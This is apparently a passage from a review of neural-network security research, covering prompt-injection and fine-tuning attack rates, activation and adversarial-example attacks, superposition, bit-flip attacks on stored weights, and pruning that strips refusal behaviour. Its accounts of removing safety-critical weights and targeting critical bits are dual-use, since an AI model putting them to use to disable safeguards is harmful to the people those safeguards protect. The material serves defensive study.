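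The evidence comes from versions of one model, and versions saved from the same training run are not independent. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine models, also derived from Llama-3-8B, that others had already fine-tuned. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to be more effective than input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a clear correlation between the two.

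We can rank two ways of deploying the same model by how much access they give an attacker, since a downloadable copy exposes more than a chat service, but we cannot rank two models deployed in the same way by this measure. In a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), attackers controlled part of an email, file or web page that an AI agent would read. They had the same access to all 13 models, but their success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

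Companies can reduce attackers' access by keeping weights on their own servers, closing fine-tuning services or giving the model documents as text instead of vectors. The results for representation rerouting suggest that this can help a great deal, since attackers restricted to inputs reached a success rate of 28 percent, compared with 66 percent for those with deeper access. But a company cannot block inputs without making the model useless. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, in which every model failed at least once on every behaviour the attackers targeted.

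For models whose weights are public, *TamperBench* (2026) provides a standard set of fine-tuning and other tampering attacks, and measures both harmful answers and general ability afterwards. The results can be used to rank two open models. But the benchmark depends on known attacks, as did the tests by Che and colleagues and Howard's list of Windows features.

### Attack surface as an amount of control

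Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a model's output an attacker can dictate by changing a given amount of its activations. Fort chose a random sequence of tokens as the target, then searched for a change to the activations of the first few input tokens, just after the embedding, that would make the model produce exactly that sequence. The longest sequence that the attack could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of input tokens under attack:

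longest forced output = κ × number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls

Fort called κ the attack multiplier. For Pythia-70M it was 24.2, so an attacker who controlled one token's activations could dictate about 24 tokens of output.

Wider models have more activations per token, so Fort also calculated "attack resistance", the number of bits an attacker must control to determine one bit of output. In Pythia-70M, one token has 512 activations of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits, so the 24.2 output tokens that an attacker can determine by controlling those activations take about 378 bits. Dividing 8,192 by 378 gives an attack resistance of 21.7.

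| Model | Activations per token | Attack multiplier | Attack resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

The small variation in resistance that Fort emphasised holds mainly within the Pythia family. Phi-1, a Microsoft model, has the same number of activations per token as Pythia-1.4B but three times the resistance. The measure can therefore distinguish two models that look alike from the outside, which the level of access cannot. It also distinguishes Pythia-410M from Pythia-1.4B, which have the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

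Fort's results suggest that a system could reduce an attacker's control by letting retrieved documents write to only part of each activation vector, since the length of the forced output fell in proportion to the fraction of activations the attacker could change. Putting unrelated text between the attack and the output helped much less. In Pythia-70M, 100 tokens of such text made no visible difference, and after 2,000 tokens the attacker could still dictate about 8 tokens.

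The largest reduction came from restricting the attacker to text. In Pythia-70M, Fort needed to replace about 8 input tokens to force a single output token, whereas changing activations equivalent to a twenty-fourth of one token's was enough. Text was more efficient per bit, at about 8 bits of input per bit of output, but it gave the attacker less control because a token carries only 15.6 bits and its activations carry 8,192. Fort concluded that turning input into tokens is a powerful protection, and warned that systems lose it when they insert images or retrieved documents directly as vectors.

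It is less clear that a lower multiplier makes a model safer. Fort measured control over random sequences, but an attacker who wants a harmful answer doesn't need to choose every word of it. Fort also set no limit on how much the attacker could change the activations, and did not test whether models with high resistance are harder to jailbreak.

### The dimension of adversarial regions

Fort argued that attacks succeed when the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues had already tried to measure how many dimensions are available to an attacker of a classifier. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), they counted the perpendicular directions in which a small change to an input makes a network misclassify it.

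One method for finding attack directions starts from the gradient, the direction in which a small change increases the network's error fastest. A change of the same size in another direction can also work if it has enough of the gradient's effect. Suppose it needs at least a fraction α of that effect. For perpendicular directions, the squares of these fractions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of them can work. If a fifth of the effect is enough, up to 25 perpendicular directions can work.

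Tramèr and colleagues first tested two simple networks that recognise handwritten digits. They found an average of 44.28 adversarial directions per image in one network, of which 24.87 also fooled the other. Random combinations of the directions they found fooled the first network 99 percent of the time and the second 89 percent. With two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24.

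The number of directions can therefore be used to rank two networks, provided the attacker may change the input by the same amount in each. It also matters in practice because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, larger adversarial regions are more likely to overlap between models, which lets an attacker develop an attack on one model and use it on another. The formula suggests that a designer could reduce the number by making the network's error rise less steeply or moving its decision boundaries further from ordinary inputs.

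However, the boundaries were difficult to move. When Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained one of two networks, the average distance between the networks' boundaries in the adversarial direction rose only from 0.32 to 0.63. Attacks developed on the other network had to move an input about 2.3 units to fool the adversarially trained one, which was within the 5 units the attacker was allowed.

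*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) extended this idea by studying how an attack's success depends on the number of dimensions the attacker may use. *PubDef* (2023) used the same idea to design a defense against attacks developed on public models. If these attacks occupy only a few dimensions, training on a few of the attacks should protect against the rest. An analysis of three images gave some evidence that attacks developed on robustly trained models occupy few dimensions.

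Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured a different region, the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence. They generated many such images from random noise and calculated the region's effective dimension from the variance λ of the images in each direction:

effective dimension = (sum of the λ values)² / (sum of the squared λ values)

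A set of images that varies equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others has an effective dimension of 10. In the main experiment, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers, real photographs of one class had an effective dimension of about 10, but the region that an ordinary network recognised as that class had about 3,060. Nearly all of the images generated from that region looked like noise to a person. A region that fills so much of the space is close to every image, so a small change can move a picture of a dog into the region for cats.

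Across 18 networks, those that classified more images correctly under attack had confident regions of lower dimension, and the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. In those networks, a few classes had dimensions of around 100, and the images generated for them began to look like real horses, dogs and deer. But the relationship was uneven. One network classified 43 percent of images correctly under attack, although its classes had dimensions from about 1,400 to 3,000.

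Of the measures considered here, this one has the clearest connection to robustness. It can rank two networks, and Salvatore and colleagues found the same tendency with larger images. They also showed, for a simplified region shaped like an ellipsoid, that lowering the dimension increases the typical distance an attacker has to cover. But none of the 18 networks was trained to have lower-dimensional regions, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would make a network more robust. All the networks were image classifiers, and Salvatore and colleagues left language models to future work.

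## Whether a network's weaknesses are bugs

After a successful attack on a mail server, engineers look for the bug and patch it. It is less clear that a successful attack on a neural network reveals a bug, because faulty behaviour is behaviour that differs from what the developers intended. Howard and colleagues built this comparison into their definition of a vulnerability. They model a system as a state machine, which consists of a set of states, a set of starting states, a set of actions and the transitions that those actions cause. The system's behaviour is the set of all sequences of states and actions it can go through. They then compare a machine for the actual system with one for the intended system:

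vulnerable behaviour = actual behaviour − intended behaviour

In their example, the intended machine processes strings of up to 512 characters and, if a string is longer, reports an error and stops. The programmer forgets to check the length, so the actual machine handles short strings correctly but executes code hidden in a long one. The subtraction leaves the runs in which the machine executes the contents of a long string. Adding the length check removes those runs and changes nothing else.

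The missing check gives the actual machine an extra transition. An extra state, starting state or action also counts as a vulnerability, for example when a program starts with memory it should have cleared. Behaviour that the actual machine lacks does not count, so a program that starts correctly and then does nothing has no vulnerability by this definition.

### The missing specification

For a neural network, the actual machine is fully known, because the weights and the arithmetic determine the output for every input. The intended machine is harder to define. It could be the arithmetic that the engineers programmed, but the network nearly always carries that out correctly, so a successful attack would expose no vulnerability. It could instead be the task, such as recognising dogs in photographs, but nobody has written down the right answer for every possible input. Developers train networks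 largely because they can't write such tasks down as rules.

Developers have partial substitutes for a specification. A test set lists the right answers for particular inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs that aren't on the list. A written policy, such as a rule that a chat model must not help anyone build a weapon, covers every request, but people have to interpret it and may disagree about whether a given answer breaks it.

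The most precise substitute is norm-bounded robustness. It takes an input x with a known label y and requires the network f to give the same answer for everything nearby:

f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x

Any exception is part of the actual behaviour, not the intended behaviour, as Howard and colleagues require. But people choose ε and the distance measure, and the rule covers only inputs near labelled examples. A rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, though it may be far from the original pixel by pixel. In text, adding the word "not" is a small change that can reverse the right answer.

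An altered copy of a model is an easier case, because the original can serve as the intended machine. If someone edits the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, its new answers clearly differ from the original's. But this comparison also picks up every harmless side effect of the edit, and it can't reveal weaknesses that the original already had.

### Exploits as programs for an unintended machine

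Security researchers also describe an attack as a kind of programming. According to *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019), Sergey Bratus introduced the term "weird machine" to make this connection. The term had several informal meanings until 2017, when Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* defined it formally.

Dullien models the program a developer intended to write as a finite-state machine, which the real program emulates on a general-purpose computer. Some of the computer's states represent states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly during transitions between them. Dullien calls the rest weird states, because they have no meaning in the intended machine. When an attacker gets the computer into a weird state, the program's code keeps running, but on data it wasn't written to handle. Each further input then works like an instruction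 to a machine that nobody designed, called a weird machine. An exploit programs the weird machine to violate one of the intended machine's security properties.

Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs and releases a secret only to someone who sends its password. One version uses a plain array, and the other uses linked lists, in which each entry contains a pointer to the next. The attacker can flip one bit of memory.

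In the linked-list version, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker stores and retrieves several pairs, so that the defender's pair ends up next to one of the attacker's.
2. The attacker flips a bit that moves a pointer forward by one cell, so the server now reads the attacker's entry one cell off.
3. The attacker sends their own stored secret, which the server mistakes for a password.
4. The server frees three cells, one of which holds the defender's password, and overwrites that password with a number the attacker can predict.
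5. The attacker sends this number and receives the defender's secret.

Dullien proves that flipping a bit in the array version gives an attacker no significant advantage. An attacker who can't flip bits could achieve the same result with at most 10,000 extra messages.

The idea of input as a program fits neural networks well. By controlling the activations of one token, Fort's attacker dictated about 24 tokens of Pythia-70M's output, and was in this sense programming the model. The formal definition is harder to apply because it depends on the intended machine. Dullien writes that it is "impossible to even define" a software flaw without considering what a bug-free version would have been. Nobody has a map from a network's activations to the states of an intended machine, and each layer will process any vector it receives, so nobody can sort the activations into valid and weird ones.

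If weird activations are defined as those that ordinary inputs never produce, the definition may cover harmless ones, because it only measures how unusual an activation is. For example, a question in a rare dialect might produce unusual activations and still get a correct answer.

Dullien's security properties are more useful here, because a developer can state one without specifying the rest of the system. For example, a developer can require that an AI agent never send a user's emails to a stranger. An input that makes the agent break this rule is an exploit in the practical sense, whatever happened inside the network. But knowing that the rule was broken doesn't tell the developer which part of the network needs repair.

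### Useful but fragile features

Researchers have also argued over whether adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed them to patterns in the data that are useful for classification but easy to disrupt. They use "feature" for any function f that turns an input into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

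- A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, which means that it tends to point to the right class.
- It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input.

Suppose an attacker can reduce y × f(x) by 0.5. A feature with an average of 0.9 drops to 0.4 and still indicates the right class, but one with an average of 0.3 drops to −0.2 and indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because it rewards accuracy on unaltered inputs.

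Ilyas and colleagues tested this by changing each training image slightly so that an existing network put it in another class, then labelling it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
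| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10 percent accuracy. In the last row, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned the visible shapes would do worse than chance. The small changes must therefore have contained information useful for recognising real cats. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a much more robust network.

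On this account, the network does what its training rewarded. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because the network fails only by a standard of similarity that people chose and that was never part of the training. They acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't fit this account, such as those Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images.

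Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the fragile features are. They trained networks without labels, then measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. With one method on CIFAR-10, networks trained on images containing only robust features reached 79 percent of the performance achieved with the original images, and those trained on images containing only fragile features reached 43 percent. With the least successful of the four training methods, the figure for fragile features was 31 percent. They therefore regard these features as shortcuts that work for one kind of training. They also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust images had limited robustness against stronger attacks.

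Other evidence suggests that people can make some sense of the fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed how computers would label adversarial images, and did well above chance for most of the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns that are entangled with recognisable ones.

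### How interference adds up

The rival explanation is that adversarial examples result from superposition, in which features are overlapping directions in the space of activations. Interference between these directions is usually small because few features are active together, but an attacker can increase it by activating many at once.

Let t be the direction of a target feature, and suppose m other features each overlap it by e, meaning that the dot product of their direction with t is e. All the directions have length 1, and the m features are at right angles to one another. An attacker who adds an amount a of each feature changes the activations by a length of a√m. If the total change must have length 1, then a = 1/√m. Each feature adds a × e to the target's reading, so together they add:

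m × (1/√m) × e = e√m

With 25 features and an overlap of 0.1, the attacker raises each feature by 0.2. Each increase adds 0.02 to the target's reading, for a total of 0.5. Raising a single feature by 1, a change of the same Euclidean length, would add only 0.1.

A network can suppress small interference by subtracting a fixed amount from each reading and setting negative results to zero. If the network subtracts 0.3, the attack through one feature has no effect, but the attack through 25 features still leaves a reading of 0.2 for a property that is absent from the input. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that these false readings become inputs to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

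An attacker who could set the activations directly would do better to move them along t, which changes the reading by 1. Interference matters more to an attacker who can only change inputs. In the toy networks used to study superposition, each feature has its own input number, and the limit applies to the change in these numbers. The other features can then shift the reading by at most the square root of the sum of their squared overlaps with the target, even if they also overlap one another.

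If 100 feature directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps between a target feature and the other 99 add up to 4. An attacker who may raise and lower those 99 features can therefore shift the target's reading by 2, twice as much as by changing the target's own input. With 20 features at right angles in 20 dimensions, the shift is zero.

### Experiments on superposition and robustness

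Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to an attacker who could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length. They hesitated to apply this to real networks, because adversarial examples already had convincing explanations that did not involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 30 networks that each compressed 100 features into 20 numbers. They varied how often the features were active, from always to a tenth of the time. The networks with rarer features used more superposition and were more vulnerable. Under Elhage and colleagues' attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced both, and in the networks they compared, it halved the average interference between features.

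The relationship between superposition and vulnerability had exceptions. Vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, an image classifier, in versions that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the full list of features in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few directions chosen from a large set. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18, an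 attack that improved its changes over many steps raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) avoids the problem of the missing specification by using an artificial task in which the right answer can be calculated for every altered input. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the right answer did not.

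Stevinson and colleagues studied networks that compressed classes into fewer dimensions than there were classes. The best change to the input for turning class j into class k should depend on how each input number's direction overlaps with the difference between the directions of k and j. They compared this prediction with the changes found by a standard attack that follows the gradient. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random changes gave about zero.

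Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements of features. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5 percent of attacks on one worked on another. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98 percent of attacks transferred. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they placed the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

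Fragile patterns in the data can't easily explain this last result, since the data did not prevent the uncompressed networks from being robust. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with rebuilt images shows that the data matters too, but removing features from the data may also reduce the need for superposition. Both accounts can therefore be true. Gorton and Lewis propose that training on mislabelled images works because the attacks contain mixtures of directions that are useful for recognising real objects.

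Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which classify images, with a narrow layer just before the output. When an attack changed a classification from "truck" to "car", for example, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They measured how well the overlaps in the output layer predicted such side effects. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

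| Dimensions for 10 classes | Accuracy without attack | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

Interference predicted the attacks well only when the layer was narrow enough to affect accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary, because an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

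### Doubts about the measurements

Shi, Li and colleagues reviewed this evidence in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026). They accept that the controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but consider it unresolved how common or necessary this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. One reason is that the experiments measure superposition indirectly and in different ways. The ResNet18 experiment relies on the accuracy of the autoencoders, and nobody has tested whether adversarial training improves this accuracy for a reason other than reduced overlap between features, such as making activations simpler to rebuild.

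Sparse autoencoders are also an uncertain guide to a network's features. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gets a different result with another measure, which estimates the number of features from how evenly activity is spread across an autoencoder's directions. By this measure, adversarial training increased the number of features when the task was simple for the size of the network and reduced it when the task was demanding. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, one would expect adversarial training to reduce superposition in both cases.

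Shi and colleagues raise a further problem with the test in which every attack failed. Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, which also increased its capacity, so the test can't show whether reducing overlap helps a network of fixed size. In the vision transformers, robustness to attack stayed low and nearly constant as the layer narrowed. This fits poorly with the claim that superposition is the primary cause of vulnerability, since wider layers had much less interference. However, the attacks may have been strong enough to defeat all the networks.

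### What patching could mean

If superposition causes a network's weaknesses, it supplies part of the missing specification. Gorton and Lewis describe superposition as a network simulating a much larger one whose features overlap less. In Dullien's terms, the larger network would be the intended machine and the real network its emulator. An adversarial input would then produce something like a weird state, in which the readings no longer match the features present. However, nobody can write down the larger network, and it could still rely on the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

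Unlike the missing length check, interference cannot be repaired in one place. The overlaps that cause it also allow the features to fit. Widening the network would reduce the overlap, but would probably require far more weights. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream and more than 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Giving each token its own dimension would require a stream at least 31 times as wide, before allowing for any other features. A matrix mapping one vector of this width to another would need nearly a thousand times as many weights.

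Adversarial training may reduce the number of features a network represents while keeping its width the same. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) repeated the toy experiments of Gorton and Lewis and found that adversarially trained networks had less superposition because they dropped more features. This repair is like removing functions from a program. Elhage and colleagues could eliminate superposition entirely only by training against changes 80 percent as large as the input.

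Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is the primary cause, the trade-off between robustness and efficiency is unavoidable. The evidence doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable for all tasks. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only adversarial training finds that classifier.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of a known attack. Dullien warns that blocking only one way of exploiting a software flaw is like banning one idiom in a programming language, because attackers can usually write the same program differently. He prefers defenses that detect many kinds of weird state and stop the program. A network's developers could stop the computation when too many features are active, but a detector that counted active features in the last stage of ResNet18 would hardly register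 the one-step attack.

Fine-tuning can have side effects too, since strengthening one feature may also strengthen others that overlap it. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Minegishi and colleagues, who used this to explain why training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave more widely. In one experiment, they removed the half of the training examples whose features were closest to toxic ones. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a larger reduction than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

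A more selective repair would protect a few features and leave most of the superposition in place. Stevinson and colleagues forced one class in their artificial task to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. By the calculation above, an attacker also can't shift such a feature's reading through the others, because every overlap is zero. Reserving one dimension for a feature uses little of a stream with thousands of dimensions, but the developer has to know which features need protection and where the network represents them.

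## Whether a network has critical parts to protect

Security engineers often advise securing the weakest link, which assumes that someone can find it. In a mail server, the code that checks passwords is an obvious candidate. For neural networks, the evidence is mixed. Some behaviour depends on very few numbers, but networks also compensate for damage, and researchers can often change the same behaviour in many places.

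It is easy to confuse three claims about critical parts, and each one needs a different test.

| Claim | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The network resists random damage | Change weights at random and measure the loss |
| The network resists chosen damage | Search for the most harmful change and measure the loss |
| Protecting one part would be enough | Hold that part fixed and let an attacker change everything else |

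Suppose a network has a billion weights and stops working if one particular weight is removed. Removing a weight at random will almost never break the network, but an attacker who knows which weight is critical can break it with a single change. Locking that weight would prevent this attack, but the attacker could still change the others.

### Random and chosen memory faults

Studies of memory faults show the clearest contrast between random and chosen damage. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and cosmic rays or low voltage can flip bits by accident. An attacker can flip them deliberately with Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The program has to run on the same machine as the model, but it doesn't need permission to write to the model's memory.

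In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied how flipping a single bit affects 19 image classifiers. They cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5 percent. But in most of their own networks, they found at least one bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than 90 percent.

The cause was the way computers store numbers. A computer stores the weight 0.15625, for example, as 1.25 × 2^−3. Flipping one of the less important bits changes it to 0.15625828, which makes no difference, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to 1.25 × 2^125, which overwhelms everything else the network computes. In most of the networks, 40 to 50 percent of the weights had a bit that could reduce accuracy by more than a tenth, so there was no small group of weights to guard. Storing the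 weights in a coarser format reduced this share from 50 percent to 1 or 2 percent in networks that recognise handwritten digits.

Hong and colleagues also estimate that a random flip in VGG16, one of the larger classifiers, has at least a 1.3 percent chance of doing this much damage. At that rate, 2,600 random flips would include about 34 harmful ones. So the tolerance in the earlier experiment can't hold for every number format and every kind of random error.

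Developers often store language model weights as 8-bit integers to save memory. Integers have no exponent, so flipping one bit changes a weight by at most about half its range. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped random bits in four such models, running 1,000 trials on each. They counted a trial as a failure if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. Llama-2-7B's perplexity is normally about 5.

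| Model | Random flips per trial | Trials that failed | Worst perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9 million | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 |

Liu and Chen attacked eight models with an algorithm that chose which bits to flip, and each model failed after 2 to 18 flips. They also traced some of the random failures in a smaller model and found single bits that could cause a collapse. Flipping one such bit in Llama-2-7B raised the model's perplexity from 5 to about 22,000.

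These results are consistent if critical bits exist but are extremely rare, because a model can then survive millions of random flips and still collapse after one chosen flip. Each trial flipped any given bit with a probability of 0.0003. If each failure came from a single critical bit, Llama-2-7B would have about three such bits among 52 billion, and Qwen2.5-7B would have a little over a hundred. The estimate for Llama-2-7B is very rough because it rests on a single failure.

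Resistance to random damage also depends on where the damage occurs. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) put random faults into the computation instead of the stored weights and observed abnormal behaviour in 21.7 percent of runs with one fault and 85.6 percent of runs with eight. Larger models may be more resistant. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) reports that after 5,000 bit flips, a model with 70 billion weights had an accuracy of 0.584, while one with 1.5 billion had 0.048. It attributes the difference to the redundancy of larger models, though 5,000 flips also affect a much smaller share of a larger model's weights.

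### Large activations and super weights

The damage from a changed weight depends on the activation that the weight multiplies:

change in output = activation × change in weight

In OPT-125M, a small language model, Liu and Chen found a channel (one position in the activation vector) with a value of about 6, while the channels around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same bit flip in a weight therefore does about thirty times as much damage when the weight multiplies that channel. They verified one critical bit in each of three models, and all three bits belonged to weights that multiply unusually large activations.

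Some of these large activations come from single weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-7B depends on one such weight in an early MLP block. Setting it to zero reduced average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1 to 35.1 percent and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Setting 7,000 other large weights to zero, some of them larger than this one, left accuracy at 69.2 percent.

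Such a weight, called a super weight, multiplies an activation that is already large and writes a huge value into the residual stream, where it stays the same through the later layers. One effect is to lower the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned a probability of 81.4 percent to "cold". Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 percent. Restoring the huge value but not the weight recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must matter in other ways too.

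Yu and colleagues found no more than six super weights in any model. Two chat models had them in the same places as the models they were fine-tuned from, so an attacker could locate the super weights in a public model and target the same positions in models fine-tuned from it.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights at the published positions. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights from the same type of matrix and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But the super weight in Llama-7B was not the largest, so size is a poor way to find super weights, and the five unaffected models may have them elsewhere.

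Other evidence suggests that the degree of concentration varies between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one channel made LLaDA-8B repeat itself endlessly, whereas removing the corresponding channel from Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly. Training choices also matter, including the choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion weights that Park and colleagues trained with a different optimizer to avoid the usual extreme activations. A developer may therefore be able to prevent this kind of critical part from forming.

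Even after training, a developer can spread out a critical part without changing what the model computes. Liu and Chen rotate the activations X and make the opposite change to the weights W. If Q is the rotation and Qᵀ reverses it, the output is the same:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

With two channels, a rotation can turn the values (6, 0) into (4.2, 4.2). Spreading the 6 evenly over 512 channels puts about 0.27 in each, which is close to the size of an ordinary activation, so no single weight multiplies an extreme value.

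After rotation, none of the random trials failed. Six of the eight models withstood 100 chosen flips, and the other two withstood 79 and 99. Reproducing the three verified one-bit faults took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes, although Liu and Chen note that a different attack might need fewer. They didn't test attacks on some other stored numbers, such as the scale factors that convert the integers back into weights. Since the rotated model computes almost exactly the same function as the original, the critical bits must have come from how the function was stored.

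### The weights and directions behind refusal

A super weight affects nearly everything a model does. For safety, it matters more whether a specific behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, depends on a small part of the network. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that about 3 percent of the weights in two Llama-2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for general ability. Removing these weights raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from zero to over 90 percent, while average accuracy on ordinary tests fell from 58 percent but stayed above 50 percent.

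The result was similar for ranks, the simple components that add up to a weight matrix. About 2.5 percent of them were critical for safety in this sense.

Refusal depends on more weights than these percentages count. A model has to understand a harmful request to refuse it, and the weights it uses for that also help it understand harmless requests. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without sparing those that also mattered for general ability, accuracy fell to about 35 percent. The 3 percent is the part of the refusal mechanism that the model can lose while remaining useful, so it is the part that most interests someone who wants a capable model without refusals.

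Researchers have also traced refusal to very few directions in a model's activations. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these directions form a region with up to five dimensions in every model tested. Joad and colleagues later described a core of features common to different kinds of refusal, plus features specific to each kind. Refusal is still very concentrated if it occupies five dimensions out of thousands. But many layers can write to the same direction, so finding it doesn't identify a small set of weights to lock.

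In the work on refusal, researchers searched for the parts that mattered most and damaged those, so the results provide little evidence about random damage. For comparison, Wei and colleagues removed weights at random. This made the models less safe, but it also damaged their general ability. Accuracy on ordinary tests had dropped below 50 percent by the time they had removed 10 percent of the weights.

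### How networks compensate for missing parts

If a behaviour depends on a few parts of a network, removing one of them should greatly impair that behaviour. Sometimes the effect is much smaller than expected because later parts of the network change what they contribute.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured the effect on the score of the model's preferred next token. At the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. In some cases another attention layer contributed more than before. Some late MLP blocks that normally lowered the preferred token's score also lowered it less.

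The effect is surprising because nobody had trained the model to cope with missing parts. Its developers did not use dropout, which switches off random units during training. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can compensate.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads, using general text and models from several families. They measure it by comparing a head's own contribution to the correct token's score with how much that score drops when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

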